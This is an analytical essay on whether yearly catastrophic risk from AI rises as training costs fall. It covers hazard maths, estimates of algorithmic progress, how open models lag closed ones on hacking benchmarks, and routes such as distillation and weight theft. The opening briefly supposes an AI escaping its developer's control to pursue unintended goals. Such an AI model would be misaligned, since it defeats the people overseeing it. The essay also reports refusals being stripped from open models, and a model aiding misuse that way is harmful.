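# Does the yearly risk from advanced AI rise as it gets cheaper and spreads?

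## Flat or rising: the question and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe. People could use a capable system to design a pathogen or to attack the networks that run power and water, and a developer could lose control of a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Those who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do once the capabilities exist, and many of the proposed strategies are close to one of two extremes.

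Under *indefinite management*, the world lives with dangerous AI capabilities and contains them year after year, with no end date, through security, monitoring, law and technical safeguards. A *one-time exit* is a single risky transition meant to end the yearly danger or make it very small. One candidate is to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and have it take over the work of protection, in the hope that its builders got its goals right. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing such a system to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition in his comparison is ordinary human mortality rather than danger from AI, so his results do not carry over directly. The comparison is still useful because a patient's willingness to have the operation depends on how ill they are and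 whether they are getting worse.

If the yearly danger under management is small and flat, people can wait for decades and use the time to make the exit safer. If it rises, each year of waiting is more dangerous than the last. If it falls far enough, the exit may never be worth its risk. One reason to suspect a rise is that training an AI system to a given level of capability has been getting cheaper, which puts that capability within reach of more people. Whether the danger rises as more people gain access is a harder question, and answering it requires defining a few terms first.

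### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The *hazard rate*, or yearly hazard, is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, provided that none has happened before. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live and machines run. *Survival Analysis, Master Equation, Efficient Simulation of Path-Related Quantities* defines it more generally as the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Few newborns will die at the age of 100, because few will live that long, but the hazard at that age is high, since it is the chance that someone who reaches 100 will die within the year.

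The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the idea to civilisation as a whole. By a catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. (The arithmetic also works for lesser disasters, as long as "survival" then means getting through the period without one.) *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over a period. Write X for that sum, and the chance of surviving the period is

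S = e^(−X)

If the hazard is 0.5% every year (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), X over 50 years is 0.25. The chance of surviving those 50 years is e^(−0.25), or about 78%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 22%. This is a little less than the 25% given by simple addition, which also counts the risk in years after a catastrophe has already happened. The chance of survival halves about every 139 years. After 200 years the cumulative risk reaches 1, or "100%", but the chance of having survived is still 37%.

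The illustrative risk of half a percent a year is more than four thousand times the upper bound on the natural risk of human extinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. That bound, one in 870,000 a year, comes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who estimated it from the record of natural catastrophes and the lifespans of other mammal species.

Most real estimates of the hazard start from forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic model of what science is worth if it also creates dangers, has an annual "peril rate" as its key parameter. The rate comes from the probabilities that participants in a forecasting tournament gave for major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. If the hazard is flat, a 10% chance of catastrophe over 50 years works out at about 0.21% a year. But the same 10% also fits a hazard that stays near zero for forty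 years and then rises sharply. A single long-range forecast therefore cannot show whether the hazard is flat or rising, and anyone who converts it into one yearly number has assumed that the hazard is flat.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly hazards, stays finite however long the period. With a constant hazard above zero, that sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. How much this should worry someone depends on the period they care about. A flat hazard of 0.05% a year gives about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years, which many people would call a success.

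### State risk and step risk

The two strategies carry different kinds of risk. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while a *step risk* arises once, when the world moves from one condition to another. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020).

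Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. This gives people a reason to deal with state risks early. There is no such general reason to hurry with step risks, because the danger starts only when the transition starts, and its size does not usually depend on how long the transition takes. Delay may therefore help or hurt, depending on the case. It helps if it gives engineers time to test their safeguards.

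The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. This fits the case where developers build a superintelligence, its goals turn out to be good or bad, and that settles the outcome. But if the world gets through the arrival of dangerous AI without settling the outcome, and the systems mostly do as their users ask, somebody has to guard against malicious and careless users every year. AI is then a state risk, much as nuclear weapons became once several states had them. Indefinite management means living with that state risk, while a one-time exit trades it for a step risk. At a flat 0.5% a year, 50 years of management would carry about the same risk of catastrophe as an exit with a 22% chance of catastrophe and no risk afterwards.

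A third course would be to stop developing AI and so avoid both, but whether this works depends on where the danger comes from. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the danger of developing new technology, such as the work of a frontier virology laboratory, from the danger of technology a society already has. Stopping development ends the first kind but leaves the second at its existing level. If the halt is permanent, that constant hazard makes long-run survival impossible in their model. A halt before dangerous systems exist can therefore avoid the state risk, but a later halt is another form of indefinite management because people must still guard the systems that already exist.

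### Four factors of the yearly hazard

To say anything about how the hazard moves, it helps to split it into parts that people can study separately. A simple split has four:

- the number of actors (companies, states, groups, individuals) with access to a dangerous capability;
- the chance that any one of them, in a given year, makes a catastrophic attempt or a catastrophic error;
- the chance that the attempt or error would lead to catastrophe if nobody stopped it;
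- the chance that defences fail to stop it.

The second factor covers both malice and accident, so a company losing control of its own system counts as an error. As long as the risks are small, the yearly hazard is roughly the product of the four factors. Take some invented inputs: 100 actors, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attempt or error by each, a 10% chance that it would work and a 50% chance that defences fail. The product is 0.5%, the same as the flat baseline.

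Because the hazard is a product, its growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, if all are continuously compounded. If the number of actors doubles every two years, or grows about 35% a year, and the other three factors stay constant, the hazard also doubles every two years. For the hazard to stay flat, the other factors together must shrink by about 35% a year. If the middle two don't change, the chance that defences fail has to halve every two years. The table shows the invented numbers over ten years.

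| Factor | Start | Year 10, only access changes | Year 10, defences keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors with access | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt or error, per actor | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it would work | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that defences fail | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Yearly hazard | 0.5% | about 16% | 0.5% |

(At 16% the risks are no longer small. Two successful attempts may fall in the same year, and the exact chance of at least one is 14.8%.)

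As the last column shows, defences that let through one in two dangerous attempts at the start can let through only one in 64 after ten years, and one in 2,048 after twenty, if the hazard is to stay flat. While access is spreading, the hazard can stay flat only if a growing factor is offset by one or more others that shrink at the same rate. Anyone who assumes a flat hazard therefore needs a reason to expect the rates to match. The fact that little has happened so far is a weak reason, because a hazard of 0.5% a year will usually produce nothing for decades.

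The split is crude in ways that matter later. It treats actors as alike, though newcomers may differ from those who were there first. If the next thousand organisations to get a dangerous system are hospitals and engineering firms, the number of actors rises from 100 to 1,100 while the average chance of an attempt falls, and the hazard may hardly change. If the newcomers include the few groups that want mass casualties, the hazard could jump. The split also counts actors one at a time, although some dangers arise between them. Two nuclear rivals make one pair that could go to war and twenty make 190, so this kind of hazard can grow much faster than the number of actors. Defences also share weak points, so one flaw may let many attackers through at once. A balance is still needed, but a count of actors alone is a poor guide to the hazard.

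### Two claims about the direction

Ord makes the general case for a rising hazard. In *The Precipice* he argues that humanity's power has grown to the point where it can destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". In an interview with Andy Fitch he expected risks to "start arising at an ever greater pace", because they stem from that growing power. He accepts that technology's overall benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks. His argument about learning is probably the most important part for AI. People have made most technologies safer through trial and error. When something breaks, investigators find out why and the public demands a repair. But an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so people can't learn from one afterward. They could learn from near misses and smaller disasters, if they notice them in time.

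The narrower form of the claim is that as a dangerous capability becomes easier to access, more actors gain it, and the first factor grows. Older dangers remain, because knowledge and software are hard to take back. Even Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who defend the rival view, give "a widespread ability to engineer pathogens" as their example of a feature that raises the hazard.

"Rising" can mean different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under transformative AI, includes a case of "mounting extinction risk" in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. In a second version, it levels off at a ceiling. Neither resembles a hazard that doubles every two years. The paper assumes both shapes to see what an ideal planner would do, so they are not evidence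 that the hazard will follow either one.

On the rival claim, defence keeps pace or does better. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* describes two routes: Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technological development can speed up technical solutions, and that it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Vaccines and early detection of new diseases are examples of the first. For the second, the 2024 version has a small model in which the hazard depends on the level of technology, A, and on the share of possible consumption that society keeps for itself, x, with the rest going to safety:

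hazard = constant × A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

Here too the growth rates add. If α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2% a year, society can hold the hazard flat by shrinking x by 1% a year, and its consumption still grows by 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that a planner may eventually bring the hazard down. Poor societies accept risky technologies because they badly need the consumption. Richer ones gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protection. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for things that get worse and then better as countries grow rich.

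This result depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α. In an earlier solo paper, Aschenbrenner warned that if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe. The joint paper also gives an example in which better policy may not be enough. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, cutting the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology pushes it up in proportion to (1 + t)^k. With k at 0.5, the cumulative risk is finite and long-run survival is possible. With k at 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

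The model also assumes a single planner who can ban a risky process or fund pandemic detection on everyone's behalf. A government may be able to fill that role while only a handful of firms have a dangerous capability. Once thousands of holders in dozens of countries have it, a ban binds only those whom someone can find and force to comply. The same fall in cost that makes the first factor grow may therefore also weaken the policy meant to offset it.

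## How fast the price of a given capability falls

The number of actors with access to a dangerous capability depends partly on what it costs to build. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this case to introduce a model of why such prices fall, in which money turns into performance in two steps.

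### From dollars to performance

A developer first spends i dollars on computing and gets b operations in return, the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. The exchange rate between dollars and operations is *hardware price-performance*, f_h. The training method then turns the b operations into a model with performance p, at a rate that depends on *algorithmic efficiency*, f_a. In symbols,

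b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The price of a given capability falls as computation gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. Measurements cited by Pilz and colleagues show that the price-performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5x a year over six decades of computing, so the trend is old and fairly steady. Algorithms have improved faster, with the computation needed for the ImageNet task halving every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The two gains multiply, so if better algorithms cut the necessary computation fourfold in a year and each operation becomes 1.4 times cheaper, the price of the same performance falls 5.6-fold.

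An improvement in either step has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance. For the yearly hazard, the access effect matters most at a *danger threshold*, a fixed level of capability at which an AI system could contribute materially to a catastrophe. If reaching the threshold costs $500 million, only large companies and states can do it, but if the cost falls to $2 million, a small firm could too. A company that still spends $500 million would then get a better model than before, so a falling price does not by itself close the gap between what large and small budgets can buy.

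The model leaves some things out. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run also requires talented engineers, however much computing costs. They also distinguish performance, such as an AI model's error in predicting text, from capability, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly. Most of the estimates below use either prediction error or benchmark scores, and the price of designing a pathogen may not follow either closely.

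### Estimates of the yearly algorithmic gain

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its size N (the number of adjustable parameters) and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large N (the model's size) and D (the amount of training data) become. The researchers treated better algorithms as if they increased N and D by a fixed percentage each year, and fitted the percentages to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year, or around 22,000-fold over the period. This historical figure covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits the later stages that teach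 a model to follow instructions or reason at length, which matter much more now than they did in 2023.

The method also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any one time. One of the paper's authors calls this clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

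Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x a year by another route. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in scale, and there was enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, twelve models in all. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The performance effect, which is the gain in capability with computation held constant, would be about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the 0.55 points by which the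 leading models actually improved.

The range around the 6x estimate runs from 1x to 50x. The central estimate is 4x using the k from Llama 2 and 20x using the k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. They had too little data to test whether the gain is the same for small and large training runs, so they assumed that it is.

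What matters most for access is how much cheaper a capability becomes for the next developer once somebody has reached it, which neither estimate directly answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses this question. It is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post combines estimates of the training computation of models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, its author found the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the necessary computation fell. The median estimate across levels was 16x a year. An average using the author's own weights was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

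For example, the Chinese developer Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on benchmarks and needed roughly a tenth of the training computation.

The trend lines are unreliable. The computation needed to reach one capability level fell 2x a year, while for another level it fell about 30,000x. The steeper line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less computation. A week is too short to invent a tenfold improvement, though the line stays very steep even without Grok 3. In the comments under the full text on LessWrong, a critic said that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that reasoning models use less computation in training but more when they run. All three would make the fall look faster than it is. Even so,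 the critic expected a fall of about 13x at one index level over the following year, compared with the author's forecast of 20x.

Followers also catch up faster because they can learn from leaders. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case mentioned in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the computation. Estimates of progress at the frontier should exclude gains from distillation, since somebody had to pay for the large model first, but estimates of access should include them because the follower does not pay for that model. The follower does need to be able to use the larger model's outputs.

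The MIRI author guesses 20x a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The Epoch AI essay puts the gain across all stages of training at 10x, with an interval of 2x to 50x. Policy documents use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing one 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude. For access to an existing capability, a recent rate of around 10x a year seems a fair guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of five either way.

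### Do small developers get the same gains?

These rates would all overstate the access effect if the gains went mainly to developers with large budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000x by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements and the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the older design it replaced, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

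The rest of the gap seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loose error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. When they extended these curves to 2023 budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360x. Two changes made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. They put the decade's algorithmic gain at perhaps 20x for a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, compared with 32x from hardware alone over ten years.

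Part of the historical 3x may be a saving over a method nobody would use any more, rather than a fall in the price of something developers can already do. Suppose a developer uses the same modern Transformer recipe every year and only buys more computation. The recipe's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain Transformer. A newcomer who already knows about Transformers saves nothing from that apparent growth.

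It also suggests that the price of a given capability should fall more slowly over time. A new method that works best at large scale can sharply cut the cost of a large run. But the run is then smaller, so the next method of that kind saves less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, but the experiments are too small to support that. Epoch AI's essay points out that the curves are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or the later stages of training, and better data could well explain much of the catch-up that MIRI measured.

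In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a different method to study who gets the gains. They collected training computation and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a regression to split the differences in score into four parts: training computation, release period, developer, and a remainder specific to each model.

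Progress shared by the whole field made computation 7.5 times more effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3 times a year, which is close to the historical figure. But some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than models at the 10th. A newcomer with only published methods gets the shared progress, but has to get the other gains by hiring people who know the techniques, copying or stealing them, or finding them independently.

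The 61x figure, which is for Microsoft relative to a group of small developers, needs some care. Epoch AI's essay names Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. Larger models often generate such data, and a small model's training computation doesn't include the computation those larger models used. The computation figures for several leading closed models are outside estimates, although the broad results hold without them. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models.

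One result in their data complicates the idea that small developers gain less. The computation needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included, so at least one small developer was reaching that score with very little computation. But 15% is a low score. GPT-4.5, the top model in the data, scored 85% on the same scale, and computation explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. A capability that only the leading models have just reached may get cheaper much more slowly than one they passed years ago.

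The rate also depends on the type of task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what score the best *open-weight models*, those whose parameters anyone can download, reach for a given amount of pre-training. That score barely changed from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, including a set of graduate-level science questions, but it kept rising in mathematics. Most of the periods were only three months long, and at 3x a year, three months of progress is equivalent to about a third more computation, so the study could have missed a slow rise. Still, a rate measured in mathematics may not apply to capabilities relevant to biological weapons.

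### From price to the number of actors

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences in price within a few years. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and better algorithms cut the price by 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes that rate as a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. After four years, the price would fall by a factor of 4^4, or 256, to about $2 million. With hardware gains as well, it would be about half a million dollars.

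If algorithmic progress stopped and only hardware improved, at 1.4x a year, the run would cost about $17 million after ten years. The price would fall much more slowly, but a medium-sized company could still come to afford a run that once required a giant one.

To turn prices into actors, we need to know how many more of them can afford a run when it gets cheaper. A simple assumption is that the number able to spend X dollars falls as X rises, according to a power law:

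N(X) = c × X^(−k)

If the price falls by a factor r, the number of actors grows by a factor r^k. A fourfold fall in price therefore doubles the number of actors if k is 0.5 and quadruples it if k is 1. The value 0.5 is an unmeasured illustration, chosen to give round numbers, and the last column of the table depends on it completely. Only the first row of the table includes hardware gains.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Price of the $500 million run after four years | Growth in actors over four years, if k is 0.5 |
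|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | Hardware alone | $130 million | 2x |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | $6.2 million | 9x |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | $2 million | 16x |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | $390,000 | 36x |
| 16x | MIRI, median | $7,600 | 256x |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | $39 | 3,600x |

The last row is implausible because it implies that in four years, training today's best model will cost no more than a dinner. The catch-up rates come from about two years of data, and some of the lines behind them cover only a few months. The rates may be correct for the recent past but useless for a longer forecast, especially if savings shrink as training runs get smaller.

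In the earlier invented example, the number of actors doubled every two years. If k is 0.5, that requires the price to halve each year. Nearly all the central estimates of algorithmic progress imply a faster fall, even before hardware gains. The number of actors grows more slowly if k is much lower, or if other costs, such as staff, data and failed attempts, don't fall. A tenfold fall in the price of computation doesn't lower engineers' salaries, for example. The formula also counts everyone who could afford to train a model, whether or not they want to, and it leaves out anyone who downloads a finished model instead.

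### The price of running a model

Training a model is a one-time cost, but users also pay to run it. Developers usually charge per *token*, a word or part of a word. The appendix to the MIRI post finds that the price per token for a given level on the same benchmark index fell by a median of 37x a year up to late 2025, or 82x with the author's weights. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis with rates of 9x, 40x and 900x a year for three levels of capability.

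The price per task falls much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, 2025, quoted in the appendix) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. It then considered only open models, to control for competition between sellers, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a gain of about 3x a year from better algorithms.

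The two measures differ mainly because newer models use more tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of intermediate steps before a short answer. In the Qwen pair, the newer model needed a tenth of the training computation and costs about the same per token, but it uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Some of the measured saving in training is therefore a cost moved from the developer to the user. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, at a substantially higher running cost.

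The price per task is the better guide to the hazard, because an attacker needs a finished piece of work. The MIRI author thinks running costs hardly matter for catastrophic risk. He cites a paper in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 per success, far below the budgets of many malicious actors. His critic replied that absolute costs do matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Both may be right, at different times. If a dangerous task costs $1 million in computing when a model can first do it, few people can afford to try. If the price then falls 5x a year, the low end of the per-task range, the same task costs $1,600 four years later.

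## How finished models spread, and how far behind they are

Few of the people and organisations that use a capable AI model have trained one. The rest rent, download, imitate or, in principle, steal one. The price of training limits how many developers can create a dangerous capability, but once one of them has a finished model, others may get the same capability without paying for the training.

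### Four routes to a finished model

Most users pay for access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so they need no special hardware and not much skill. They never hold the model, which leaves the developer in control. The developer can monitor and filter requests, ban users, repair safeguards after someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

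An open-weight release gives away the model itself. Users need enough hardware and someone who can set it up, or they can pay a company that hosts open models. Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards, because copies stay on private machines. People who can modify the model can also remove its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

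Some developers hesitate before releasing a model's weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. Meta kept its Muse Spark model proprietary from April, then released an open version in the autumn, which The Indian Express discussed in *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*. Licences can add conditions, but they mostly restrain companies that worry about being sued. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, requires some businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports.

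A developer that distils a stronger model gets a cheaper, usually somewhat weaker model that it fully controls. It still needs many of the stronger model's outputs, computing power for the training run, and engineers. The stronger model's developer can close the accounts that supply the outputs, but it can't remove what the new model has already learned.

Most recent cases are accusations. Researchers at Graphistry, who tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested that it may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer a request for comment from Axios, which reported the claim in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their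 progress to distillation. If the accusations are right, a few paid accounts with a closed developer can help produce a model that everyone can download.

Someone who steals a model's weights would get the same kind of file that an open release gives the public, but possibly much earlier, even before the developer has released the model. The thief needs the skill to break in or an insider's help, and then the same hardware as anyone else to run the model. The developer can't recall the copy. Neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to announce a theft, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that thefts don't happen. Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones would also miss a stolen model, because they compare models that testers can access.

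One careless developer is enough to make a capability widely available. If five developers have it and four keep it closed, everyone still gets access when the fifth releases it.

### General capability: three or four months

The *lag* is the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in cheaper or open ones. It matters because it makes up most of the *adaptation window*, the time defenders have between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

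Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. From January 2023 to October 2025, open models reached a given score an average of 3.5 months after closed models did (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). Epoch rounds this average to three months. The lag varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time.

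In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the year so far and found a lag of four months. This time, for each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. They used a generous standard, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamplings they used to allow for noise in the scores. If they had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would have been six months.

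These two designs can give different answers for the same models. Suppose closed model A comes out in January, a better closed model B comes out in May, and an open model equal to A comes out in July. Counting forward from A's release gives a lag of six months. Counting backward from July gives only two months, because A was the best closed model until B came out in May. If no better open model appears by September, the backward lag grows to four months. So some of the change from three months to four may come from the method.

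The forward figure is more useful for defenders. In the example, they had six months to prepare for what A could do, regardless of the July figure. But the forward method has its own bias because it leaves out capability levels that no open model has reached yet, and some of those may take the longest to reach.

### Cyber capability: four to seven months

A general index is a rough guide to danger because it gives a lot of weight to harmless tasks. AISI's study is more relevant because it compared two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of hacking task.

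The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering, cryptography or finding a vulnerability. AISI sorts them by the human experience they would normally require:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security;
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years of experience;
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years;
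- 8 for experts with more than ten.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second kind is a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when new.

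AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-protected company.

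The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Those extra attempts can make up for part of the lag, but only on tasks where the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

Moonshot launched the next open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran it on the same range for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The best of those succeeded in six or seven runs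 out of ten.

On a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. If Moonshot did distil Anthropic's model, one explanation is that distillation can copy only what the stronger model outputs, and a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to learn from.

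AISI tested only hacking, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI tested both hacking and biology and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. CAISI's results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) were slightly different, because the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks that came without a malicious framing. The difference between the two groups' results matters little in the long run, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around its refusals.

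### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed frontier depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The model was about two months behind on DeepSeek's own published benchmarks, five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and eight months behind on CAISI's 16 benchmarks from five fields, some of them not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make the model look bad.

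Public tests can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Old tests also become less able to distinguish good models from better ones. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the strongest closed models. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

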